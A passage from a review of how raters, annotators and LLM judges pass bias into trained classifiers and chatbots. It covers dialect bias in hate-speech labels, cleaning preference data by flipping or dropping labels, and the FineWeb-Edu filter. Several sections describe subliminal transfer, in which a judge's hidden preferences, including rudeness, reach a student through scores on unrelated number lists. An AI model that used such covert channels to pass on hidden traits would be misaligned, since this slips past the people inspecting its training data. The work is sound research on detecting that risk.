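| Two researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| US crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers, with a more detailed scheme | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The disparity appeared with every group of annotators, including activists recruited for their expertise. The only clear exception was the "racism" label in the first dataset, which the classifier gave to 0.1% of African American English tweets and 0.3% of the others.

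Some of the gap comes from particular words. A variant of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the African American English tweets and 0.15% of the others. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap shrank in most cases but did not vanish.

A classifier can learn such a pattern even if its annotators aren't biased. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier audit of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which was trained on Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" because many of the training comments containing "gay" used the word as an insult. Those comments may all have been labeled correctly. A training experiment can separate the effect of biased labels from the effect of the texts themselves by keeping the texts the same and changing only the labels.

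Sap and colleagues also varied the information they gave annotators. They collected five new ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each. Without extra information, workers judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings of African American English tweets. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions included the tweet's likely dialect and to 30.1% when workers were instructed to consider the author's likely race. The share of ratings in which workers were offended themselves fell significantly only in the race condition, from 26.9% to 18.0%.

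*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) treats this result as evidence that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than the text. That seems right, since the tweets were the same in all three conditions. But three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### Does a machine rater add bias or pass it on?

In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) used GPT-4 and Llama-3 instead of human annotators to label seven hate-speech datasets, and trained classifiers on the machine labels for each dataset. They then tested the classifiers on tweets in African American English and Standard American English. The classifiers assigned the African American English tweets to classes such as hate, offensive, abuse and racism at a higher rate, and had a higher false-positive rate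 on them.

Okpala and Cheng also tried telling the rater which dialect a tweet was in. This made the disparity worse, and even more African American English tweets ended up in the negative classes. The same kind of information had made Sap and colleagues' crowdworkers more lenient.

Machine labeling therefore didn't remove the dialect bias. It is less clear whether GPT-4 and Llama-3 added to it, because classifiers trained on human labels show a disparity in the same direction. Suppose a classifier trained on human labels flags 17% of African American English tweets and 6.5% of standard English ones, roughly as in the crowdworker row of the table. If an identical classifier trained on machine labels for the same texts flags 26% of the African American English tweets and still 6.5% of the others, the machine labeler has added bias. If the rates are the same as with human labels, the machine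 labeler may have passed on the annotators' bias or picked up a similar one from the web.

The opposite reactions to dialect information suggest that the model raters did more than imitate uninformed annotators. An annotator who misreads a dialect can correct the mistake after learning what the dialect is. A model that becomes stricter may have learned in training to associate the dialect's name with offensive speech. The reactions may also differ because the instructions did. Sap and colleagues explained to their workers why dialect mattered, and a model might respond differently to a full explanation than to a dialect label.

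There is better evidence that models introduce errors of their own. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, three language models labeled political and social texts. Mistral and Qwen applied harmful labels far too readily, while the third model applied them too rarely. Mistral's false-alarm rate for hate speech was 60.4%. Models that err in opposite directions can't all be passing on the same human bias. None of the four prompting strategies in the study, including step-by-step reasoning and a prompt that emphasized safety, fixed the errors in every model.

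Reference labels from the original annotators would hide any bias that the rater shares with them. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) avoids this problem in the related task of recognizing emotions in tweets. For tweets with strong features of African American English, it takes reference labels only from African American annotators who are fluent in the dialect. Judged by those labels, GPT and BERT models wrongly detected anger in these tweets more than twice as often as in tweets in General American English. For SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, the false-positive rate rose from 25% in General American English to 60% in African American English. The disparity therefore remains when people who know the dialect decide what counts as an error, although the study doesn't measure how much of it a student would inherit.

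### Accuracy and stability

Lu and Smith ran the training experiment with both arms. They used film reviews (IMDB), product descriptions, political manifestos, and tweets, where the task was to tell hate speech from merely offensive language. Two versions of Qwen2.5, with three and seven billion parameters, were given three examples and then labeled the training texts. Lu and Smith trained the student, a small language model called RoBERTa, five times on each set of labels and tested it against human labels.

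The table gives average accuracy, with macro-F1 in brackets. Macro-F1 measures how well a classifier finds each class without false alarms. It weights all classes equally, so it drops sharply when a classifier misses most examples of a rare class.

| Dataset | Human labels | 3B rater | 7B rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 (93.8) | 93.3 (93.3) | 93.0 (92.9) |
| Products | 96.3 (96.2) | 66.1 (66.6) | 92.7 (92.9) |
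| Manifestos | 83.6 (79.4) | 66.0 (41.9) | 71.5 (60.6) |
| Toxic tweets | 91.1 (75.2) | 86.9 (65.2) | 83.9 (56.5) |

On film reviews, machine labels were almost as good as human ones. On toxic tweets, labels from the larger rater lowered accuracy by 7 points but macro-F1 by 19. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the raters and their students did worst on the rare classes. In value-labeling tasks, the rare class, such as hate speech, is often the one that matters most. Adding more machine labels also stopped improving the students sooner, as the error decomposition predicts.

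Machine labels made the students less stable, too. On the manifestos, 82% of test texts got the same label in all five runs when the student learned from human labels, compared with 50% when it learned from the smaller rater's labels and 30% with the larger rater's. For toxic tweets, the figures were 89%, 47% and 77%, in the same order, so the larger rater did not consistently make students more or less stable. Average accuracy can't show this instability, because two students can be equally accurate and still disagree about whose comments to remove.

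Lu and Smith tried two ways to correct the larger rater's labels. In the first, they replaced the labels the rater was least certain about with human ones. In the second, they prompted the rater several times with different examples and used a human label wherever its answer changed.

Replacing uncertain labels slightly lowered accuracy on products, manifestos and toxic tweets, but the second method recovered between 68% and 84% of the lost accuracy on those three datasets. It requires several rounds of machine labeling as well as the human labels. Some of the benefit might come from having more human labels, and a fair comparison would apply the same number of them to randomly chosen texts.

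Like confident learning, both repairs can miss a consistent bias, because a rater that always labels text in a dialect as offensive may do so with high confidence whichever examples are in the prompt.

The raters in this experiment were small even for 2025, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about current models. A better rater would shrink the gap on tasks like product classification, which have right answers. On toxic tweets, the remaining gap would also depend on whether the rater distinguishes offensive from hateful tweets the way the annotators did.

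### A student that beat its raters

In a study of biased news writing, a classifier did better than the language models that labeled its training data. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect sentences with loaded wording, such as "shockingly" in a report about vaccine supplies. Three open language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters labeled news sentences from across the political spectrum by majority vote. The final dataset had 48,330 sentences, half of them labeled biased. The team trained the classifier, a RoBERTa model about a hundredth the size of the largest of the three, on 34,000 of these sentences.

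Each model's score is the correlation between its labels and the human test labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On BABE, a dataset with expert labels, the three machine raters scored 0.57, 0.59 and 0.61, their majority vote scored 0.64, and the student trained on machine labels scored 0.66. A student trained on about 3,000 human labels from BABE scored 0.68. On BASIL, a different collection of news sentences, the student trained on machine labels scored 0.21 and the one trained on human labels scored 0.17, both of which are poor.

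The result fits the theory that a student can average out its raters' random errors. It also shows the value of cheap labels, since the machine-labeled training set was more than ten times as large as the human-labeled one. When Horych and colleagues cut the machine-labeled set to the size of the human-labeled one, the score on BABE fell from 0.66 to 0.64, while the score on BASIL barely changed.

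The two students learned from different sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. People also had some influence on the machine labels, because the team chose the three raters for their performance on BABE's training data and put similar BABE sentences with expert labels into each prompt. A developer in a new domain may not have 100 expert-labeled sentences or know which models to pick. The scores also come from single training runs, so the differences of 0.02 on BABE could be due to chance.

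The team then altered test sentences to see what each student relied on. When they inserted loaded words into neutral sentences, the student trained on machine labels correctly changed its label to biased 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the one trained on expert labels. When they replaced the name of one minority with another, which should not change the label, the machine-trained student passed 85% of the tests and the expert-trained student 90%. The machine-trained student was therefore better at detecting loaded words but slightly more sensitive to which group a sentence mentioned, and its overall score would not have revealed that sensitivity.

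### Machine raters that found human errors

Human labels can also be plainly wrong, and models can help find the mistakes. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues studied four datasets in which annotators had judged whether a text was consistent with its source. In one example, the source named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee in 2016, but the label marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent. Four language models, each with four prompts, labeled 160 examples per dataset. Two of the researchers then judged each example where the models' average label differed from the original. They did so without seeing either label, and discussed any disagreement.

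The study found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels. The experts sided with the models in 28% to 62% of the disputed cases, depending on the dataset, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of human error. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were human errors.

The team then corrected training data without further human help. They either removed or flipped the labels that contradicted the models' confident predictions, and trained a student model on the result. With a high enough confidence threshold, both methods significantly improved the student, by up to 4%, and flipping worked better than removal. Flipping or removing the same number of labels at random did not produce a similar gain, so the benefit came from using the models' predictions to select the labels.

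The study also gives a direct example of the home advantage in testing. A classifier trained on the original labels ranked second of nine models on the original test labels but eighth on the corrected ones, while GPT-4 rose from third to first. Part of GPT-4's rise comes from the method, because the experts checked only labels that the group of models disputed, and GPT-4 was in the group. If GPT-4 and an annotator made the same mistake, the wrong label usually stayed in the test data and counted in GPT-4's favor. Still, the changes in rank are large enough to suggest that some apparent losses from machine labels reflect mistakes in the human test labels.

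Two people can often settle whether a text is consistent with its source by rereading the source. In Nahum and colleagues' study, agreement between the experts rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance. But when labels concern values, a confident disagreement between models and an annotator may be label variation rather than an error, and flipping the label would erase the annotator's view. Combining models wouldn't prevent this if the models shared a bias. All three models in *Two Wrongs, No Right* underestimated the share of texts opposing abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points and labeled too many texts as neutral.

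### Tests across offensive-language datasets

Classifiers trained on one offensive-language dataset often do much worse on another. The drop can come from unfamiliar texts (covariate shift), from a different labeling rule (concept shift), or from both.

One extra set of labels would separate the effect of the new text from the effect of the new labeling rule. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on its own dataset and 70% accurate on another. If the first dataset's annotators label the second dataset's texts by their own rule, and the classifier is 82% accurate against those labels, then the new text accounts for 8 points of the drop and the new rule for the other 12.

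Most cross-dataset tests don't have these labels. For *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, Jaf and Barakat (2024) assembled ten datasets from Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and other platforms to train on one and test on the rest. The original labels included sexism and racism in one dataset, offensive and non-offensive in another, and several kinds of directed abuse in a third. To make the datasets comparable, Jaf and Barakat converted the labels to "Hate" or "Not-Hate" and discarded texts with ambiguous labels such as "abusive". "Hate" still means something different in each dataset, so a drop in accuracy combines both causes. Discarding the ambiguous texts also removes many of the cases on which the labeling rules are most likely to differ.

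Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, come closer to isolating the effect of new text. They trained a separate model on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested each model on all 14. Most of the datasets defined hate speech in roughly the same way, as attacks on people because of a protected identity. Models tested in their own language had macro-F1 scores between 75 and 96.

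Sometimes transfer did not lower the score. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, the same as the model trained on Hindi, and models trained on Arabic or Indonesian scored higher than the Persian model on Persian. But the English model scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German, 16 to 21 points below the models trained on those languages. The Chinese model scored 38 on Arabic, compared with 91 for the Arabic model and around 50 for random guessing, since about half of the Arabic test texts were hateful.

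Of the factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, similarity between the languages predicted these scores best. When the written definitions are similar, a classifier applied to different text can lose anywhere from none to almost all of its usefulness. The drops aren't due to language alone, because the datasets also came from different platforms and years, and different annotators can apply the same definition differently.

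Pooling the data did not help the smaller languages. A model trained on all 14 languages gained 5 points on Spanish but lost 16 on Persian and Malay. Models trained only on groups of languages that transferred well to each other matched or beat the single-language models in every language, but the team had used the same test results to choose the groups.

The effect of different rules is harder to find in published numbers, but there is some evidence in Davidson and colleagues' table. The first two datasets in it drew on the same collection of tweets and shared 2,876 of them. A classifier trained on the researchers' labels classified 4.8% of Standard American English tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of the same tweets for one trained on the activists' labels. The target texts and the type of classifier were identical, so the fourfold difference must come from the training data. The annotators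 probably account for some of it, but the two training sets also contained different tweets. The ratio between the rates for the two dialects hardly changed, at 1.7 and 2.0, so a rater with a stricter or more lenient rule wouldn't necessarily be fairer.

The news study contains a clearer case. BASIL distinguishes loaded wording from bias in which facts a sentence includes, and the test counted only loaded wording as positive. The classifier trained on expert labels and the one trained on machine labels both often flagged bias in the choice of facts too. Some of their apparent failure on new text was therefore a disagreement about what the label covers.

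In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) try to separate reading a text from applying a rule to it. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, including whether it targets a protected group and whether it is derogatory or hostile. A small decision tree, trained on one dataset's human labels, turns the answers into a verdict. On that dataset, this method was less accurate than ordinary training, but its performance dropped less on other datasets. For a community with a different rule, a developer could keep the questions and retrain only the tree, which needs few labels. However, the answers would still come from a language model, and whether a remark is derogatory is a value judgment, so a dialect bias in that answer could carry over to every new tree.

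## Experiments that relabel preference data or pass on a judge's traits

The students in the previous section were classifiers. Chatbots learn largely from preference pairs, in which a person has preferred one of two answers to a prompt, and a rater can relabel those too. The rater can be a reward model or a judge, which is a language model prompted to grade each answer. It scores both answers, and the developer subtracts the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's. If this gap is positive, the rater's ranking matches the person's and the developer keeps the pair. If it is negative, the developer can drop the pair or flip it, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one.

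If the person clicked the wrong button, flipping the label corrects the mistake, while dropping the pair only removes it. But suppose 100 pairs each contain a long answer and a short one, people chose the long one 60 times, and the rater always scores long answers higher. A reward model trained on the original pairs would learn a reward gap of about 0.41, which means that long answers win 60% of the time. If the 40 pairs where the rater disagrees with the person are dropped or flipped, the long answer wins in every remaining pair. Flipping also gives these comparisons more weight in the dataset, because it keeps all 100 pairs while dropping keeps only 60.

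A developer can also keep every pair but change how much each one counts. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs already judged by users of Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. A mixture of human and machine labels with learned weights produced a better reward model than the human labels alone or an unweighted mixture.

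### Dropping or flipping, one rater or several

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Some used GPT-4o as the only rater. Others used a committee of six public reward models and acted on a pair if a majority, or all six, scored the rejected answer higher. A third group used eight reward models trained on the dataset itself, and the rest relied on simpler signs of quality, such as prompt complexity.

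The team cleaned four datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful or less harmful answer in about 161,000 pairs. GPT-4 had labeled UltraFeedback, people and AI together had labeled PKU-SafeRLHF, and people had labeled HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li then trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows the average score that a reward model outside the committee gave the trained chatbots' answers. Scores are comparable only within a column.

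| Rater and treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, drop | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Committee majority, drop | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Whole committee, drop | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
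| Whole committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

The benchmark tested five ways of finding suspect preference pairs, each followed by either dropping the pairs or flipping their labels. Dropping scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons, and flipping scored lower than no cleaning in 17 of 20.

Nahum and colleagues found the opposite for factual-consistency labels, where flipping labels helped more than removing them. The difference makes sense because flipping a wrong yes-or-no label corrects it, but flipping may not fix a bad preference pair. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Neither answer was much good, so reversing the winner didn't help. Some of the flagged labels were correct,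 and flipping made them wrong.

Dropping pairs by a committee's majority vote worked better than dropping them on GPT-4o's judgment in all four datasets. Yeh and Li attribute this to the committee's diversity. When both answers were harmful, GPT-4o still had to pick one, and it kept about half of these pairs by chance. The committee tended to split on them, which made removal more likely. But the committee's members were also specialized reward models that ranked high on a public leaderboard, so the gain may not come only from using several raters. Comparing the committee with each of its members would show how much the voting contributed.

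The unanimous rule drops only the pairs that all six reward models reject, and the majority rule drops all of those plus others. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, the smaller cut lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27 and the larger one raised it to 8.48, which is hard to explain as an effect of bad labels. The scores have no margins of error, and some of these differences may come from the training runs rather than the labels.

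### Flipping a quarter of the human labels

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped labels on a larger scale. Their main aim was to combine machine labels with a few human ones, but they first wanted to remove mistakes from the human labels they would use as the standard. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then flipped every label where the model scored the rejected response above the preferred one. This reversed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

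To check the flips, the team trained one chatbot on the original labels and one on the flipped labels, then measured how often each chatbot's answers beat those of the model both had started from. With the flipped labels, the win rate rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With about 4,000 test prompts, the random error in the difference between two such rates is about 1.1 points, so the gain on HH-RLHF is clear, but the gain on TL;DR could be chance.

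Xu and colleagues conclude that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled. But many flips may have reversed minority choices rather than mistakes, since a reward model that has learned what most annotators prefer also gives minority choices a negative gap.

Ordinary disagreement could account for the whole HH-RLHF flip rate. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between annotators on that dataset. If every pair divided people three to one, two random annotators would agree $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, and a quarter of all labels would be minority choices. Real pairs vary in how much they divide people, and some of the minority choices are surely mistakes, but a rater that always sided with the majority would flip about 25% of the labels.

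From then on, the study used the flipped labels as "ground truth," including for its simulated human annotators. A later reward model matched 91.8% of the HH-RLHF labels, but another reward model had already revised those labels. The earlier model had removed much of the disagreement that makes human preferences hard to predict.

### Who decided that the chatbots improved

Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the winners in the study by Xu and colleagues. The researchers picked it because GPT models supplied other labels in their experiments, and a judge may favor text from its own model family. They also told it to value concise answers, since language models often overrate long ones. The rater that made the flips was a Llama model trained on human labels, so the rater and the judge had different developers and training.

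That rules out the simplest kind of shared bias but not a preference that many models share. Training on the original HH-RLHF labels barely improved the chatbot, which had a win rate of 51.0% with Claude as the judge. The crowdworkers' labels may have been too noisy to learn from, or the crowdworkers may have wanted something different from what Claude rewards. In the second case, flipping labels would raise the win rate by moving the data away from what the crowdworkers wanted. The win rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

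Galatolo and Beloucif found a gap of this kind with smaller models. They asked five instruction-tuned models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to relabel three datasets. On HH-RLHF, all five agreed with the human choice between 47% and 51% of the time, no better than chance. The largest, Qwen 3 14B, matched 71% of UltraFeedback's original labels, which came from GPT-4. Models may therefore agree with each other more than with people, although HH-RLHF's labels are also noisier.

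The models' internal activations did contain some information about the human preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes these activations as input, on 500 human-labeled pairs. It predicted 57–62% of the HH-RLHF choices, close to the rate at which annotators agree with each other. They then used it to relabel up to 50,000 pairs. Chatbots trained on those labels did better than ones trained directly on the 500 human labels, though here too the judge was a language model, Qwen 2.5 14B.

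Alignment training may make this worse for people whose preferences are unusual. In a model that had only been pretrained, the average activations for chosen and rejected answers differed clearly on PRISM, a collection of preferences from people in many countries. Alignment training shrank or eliminated that difference on PRISM but increased it on standard datasets. Although the finding comes from small models, it suggests that a judge may be least reliable for the groups whose views it was trained on least.

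In Yeh and Li's benchmark, GPT-4o used the same grading prompt to clean some of the datasets and to compare the resulting chatbots. Surprisingly, it did not favor its own cleaning. On HH-RLHF, the chatbot trained after GPT-4o's removals won or tied on 49% of prompts against the one trained on uncleaned data. The rate was 70.5% for the chatbot trained after removals by the committee majority. Because ties count as successes, two equally good chatbots would score above 50%.

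Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models as judges, which gives their result broader support. One was from the same QRM series as a committee member, but the other was not on the committee, and it ranked removal by committee majority first on all four datasets. The judges are still all reward models, however, and can share a bias toward longer answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows how easily this bias arises in reward models trained on HH-RLHF with some labels swapped at random. With half the labels swapped, so that they carried no information, the correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so a routine accuracy check could easily miss that many wrong labels.

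Yeh and Li's human check covered 50 prompts from one dataset, and people mostly agreed with GPT-4o on them. Yeh and Li acknowledge that preference data has no ground truth and that cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. In a better test of relabeling, the kind of people who made the original choices, including those whose labels the rater overruled, would compare the finished chatbots.

### Preference labels on meaningless numbers

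These experiments leave open how a rater's tendencies spread, because the labeled answers cover the same subjects as the test questions. A cleaner test of transfer between domains uses training material unrelated to the trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model with a hidden preference for an animal could pass it on to a student model through number sequences it had written, an effect called subliminal learning. That student learned from the biased model's own text, whereas a rater that only labels text can convey much less information.

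Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested that channel. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, continued lists of numbers and wrote five continuations for each prompt. The judge was a second copy of the same model. Its instructions declared that it loved a certain animal, such as cats. For each continuation $c$, the team computed how much the instruction raised its probability under the judge:

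$$\Delta s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{loves cats}) - \log p(c \mid \text{neutral})$$

The continuation with the highest value became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest value became the rejected answer. The team trained one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with every label swapped. With DPO, both students trained on identical numbers, so any systematic difference between them had to come from the labels.

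The team then used 50 wordings of a question that asked each student to choose its favorite animal from a list of five. The student with normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the student with swapped labels on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions, and 52% for pandas, which is about chance. A second round of DPO weakened the effect for all three animals, while a second round of ordinary training on the preferred answers strengthened it.

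Unlike most judges, the one in this experiment never stated a preference, and the team subtracted its neutral scores to isolate the animal's effect. When they instead had it compare two lists and name the better one, the effect reversed. The normal student then beat the swapped student on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge trained to prefer the animal, rather than just prompted to, gave better results for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

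### Scores in reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and tested a widely used training method. The student writes eight attempts at each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. The student learns only from its own text and one score per attempt. In this experiment, the score was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the text.

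The attempts were lists of invented words or numbers such as 3.52, and a rule blocked the animals' names. The experiment tested every combination of two students (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B), two ways of giving the judge its preference (a prompt or extra training), two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. The paper calls these 48 combinations cells. In each cell, the judge was a version of the student's own model.

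Students change during training for many reasons, so Kim and Choi always trained two from the same starting point. One had, for example, a judge that preferred elephants and the other a judge that preferred tigers. Let $B$ be the average log-ratio of the probabilities that a student gives to "elephant" and "tiger" on 40 test items. The transfer is half the difference between the two students' changes in $B$:

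$$S = \tfrac12\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

If $B$ rises by 0.05 with the elephant judge and falls by 0.02 with the tiger judge, then $S = 0.035$. The ratio of the two names' probabilities differs between the students by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07. If the tiger judge's student chose each animal 50% of the time, the elephant judge's student would choose the elephant about 51.7% of the time.

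Two cells dropped out because the student wrote too few valid lists. Seventeen of the other 46 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty of the positive findings should be false, and one more came close to that threshold. All 18 effects went in the judge's direction, with $S$ between about 0.01 and 0.08, and six occurred with lists of numbers. The study did not detect transfer in the remaining 28 cells, which doesn't prove there was none.

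Kim and Choi also tested whether the judge's preference caused the transfer. In two cells, they scored every attempt with both judges and trained the students on the average of the two scores, which removes whatever the judges disagree about. The students changed about as much as before, but the transfer disappeared.

### Four stages from a score to an answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail separately.

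The first is emission, in which the animal affects the judge's scores. Among invented words, judges favored those that shared letters with their animal's name. Among numbers, each animal shifted the judge's preference toward larger or smaller values. The number preferences largely remained when the prompt said the judge hated the animal, so much of this effect had little to do with liking the animal.

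Absorption comes next. The strings the judge favors must be ones that also move the student's preference. For the first training step, the paper gives the approximation

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $d(c)$ is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores for text $c$, and $k(c)$ is how much more likely that text becomes when the student's preference shifts slightly toward the first animal. If $d$ and $k$ are uncorrelated, the sum is about zero, however strong the judge's preference.

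The third stage is transfer, where these pushes must add up over 80 training steps while the student's own text keeps changing. The last stage is behavior, where the shift must reach the answers a user would see. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve cells and found a change in the judge's direction in only two. Neither change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

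The stages are more useful for explaining the results than for predicting them. Absorption before training correlated with the amount of transfer at about 0.5. But a rule based on absorption correctly classified only 57% of cells as showing transfer or not, while always guessing "no transfer" would have been right for 61%. Results also varied so much between training runs that a single pair of students provided almost no evidence.

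Using the same method, Kim and Choi also found that judges prompted to favor undesirable dispositions, such as rudeness, could shift a student's answers toward those dispositions.

### When the judge is a different model

The most useful finding for developers is that no cell met the criterion for transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student. When a Qwen judge scored a Llama student or the reverse, the animal still affected the scores in 45 of 46 cells, but the judge's preferences among strings were almost uncorrelated with those of the student's own model. $S$ averaged 0.002 for these cross-family judges (95% interval −0.001 to 0.005), compared with 0.016 for judges built on the student's own model. Judges with eight billion parameters also produced no detectable transfer in 16 tests, even when they came from the student's family.

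Experiments that train students on a model's text conflict on whether hidden traits can pass between different kinds of models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models through lists of numbers. After training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored tigers, a Qwen student named tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, finds transfer between models that differ in starting weights, training text, size and architecture. Those models had only been pretrained, and most were very small. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the student therefore gives some protection against hidden transfer through the judge's scores, but it may not be enough for every kind of training.

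### How far this applies to annotator bias

The animal experiments show that a bias can still pass to a model when the new texts don't contain its trigger. The student models' preferences shifted even though their training text didn't mention animals, and inspecting that text would not have revealed the cause. A rater's bias about a dialect could therefore matter even when the rater scores arithmetic exercises that contain nothing written in that dialect.

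However, neither study tested a preference a rater had learned from human annotators. The animal preferences came from a strongly worded prompt or from training meant to produce them, and the largest student had seven billion parameters. An annotator's low tolerance for swearing might have a weaker effect on a rater's scores for unrelated text, or it might affect much more of the rater's behavior. Even with the artificial traits, the shifts under reinforcement learning were far too small to explain the differences Sap and colleagues found between dialects.

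Ordinary annotator bias also spreads more easily, because a student can learn a rule about a visible feature, such as a swear word or a dialect, from a rater of any model family. In Lu and Smith's experiment, RoBERTa did worst on the same rare classes as the Qwen models that had labeled its data. Choosing a judge from another family may block the hidden transfer of traits, but it would not stop a student from learning that a dialect gets low scores. An auditor can at least look for bias tied to visible features.

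Kim and Choi's paired design could test annotator bias directly. A researcher would train two reward models on the same answers, one using strict annotators' choices and the other using lenient annotators' choices. Each reward model would then score a chatbot's answers in a domain that neither group of annotators had seen, and the researcher would train two identical student models, one on each set of scores. Effects common to both reward models would cancel out, so the remaining difference between the students would show how much of the annotators' disagreement had reached the new domain.

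## Observations of filters, guardrails and reward models in use

Researchers built most of the raters in the training experiments specifically for those experiments. Developers have also released many of the raters they use themselves, and anyone can run texts through them and compare the scores. Such an audit can show that a rater scores two kinds of text differently. It usually doesn't involve training a model on the rater's output, so it can't show how much of that difference a model would learn.

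### How a language model's scores become a filter

FineWeb-Edu is a public collection of 1.3 trillion tokens of web text, selected for educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that, to make the filter, the collection's builders had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random web pages on an additive five-point scale. A page gets one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. It gets a third point if it is coherent and introduces ideas from school curricula, and all five only if it is perfectly suited to primary or grade school. The builders chose grade-school level so that the model wouldn't favor technical pages such as research abstracts.

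They then distilled Llama's scores into a cheaper model that could rate the whole collection. An existing embedding model turns each page $x$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$. The builders left that model unchanged and fitted only a weighted sum on top of it:

$$\hat s(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$$

They chose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat s(x)$ came close to Llama's scores on 410,000 pages. Then they scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the unfiltered collection, and kept the pages whose rounded score was at least 3. The scoring took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, and the filtering removed more than 90% of the text.

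On the other 50,000 pages, the filter's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%. No person scored any of these pages, so that figure measures only how well the filter imitates Llama. The filter is almost exactly the simplest case in Li and Cai's theory, a student with fixed features that learns by a linear rule, so it should inherit the part of Llama's bias that the embedding can express and lose the rest.

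The builders trained students, which no other study in this section did. They trained one model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb and another on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Filtering by machine scores raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

They also measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Filtering lowered it on academic papers, from 12.2 to 10.2, and raised it on Reddit posts, from 23.8 to 29.9. It rose from 247 to 575 on tweets whose wording resembles that of African American users, and from 99 to 192 on tweets whose wording resembles that of white users. The educational filter therefore made the student worse at predicting informal writing, and the effect was somewhat larger for the first set of tweets, where perplexity grew by a factor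 of 2.3, compared with about 1.9 for the second. The two sets may also differ in subject, so dialect isn't the only possible reason for the larger increase.

Other developers have reused both the data and the method. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its training sources. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the original prompt for other languages and adds only the name of the language, so pages in every language must meet the same description of what suits a grade school.

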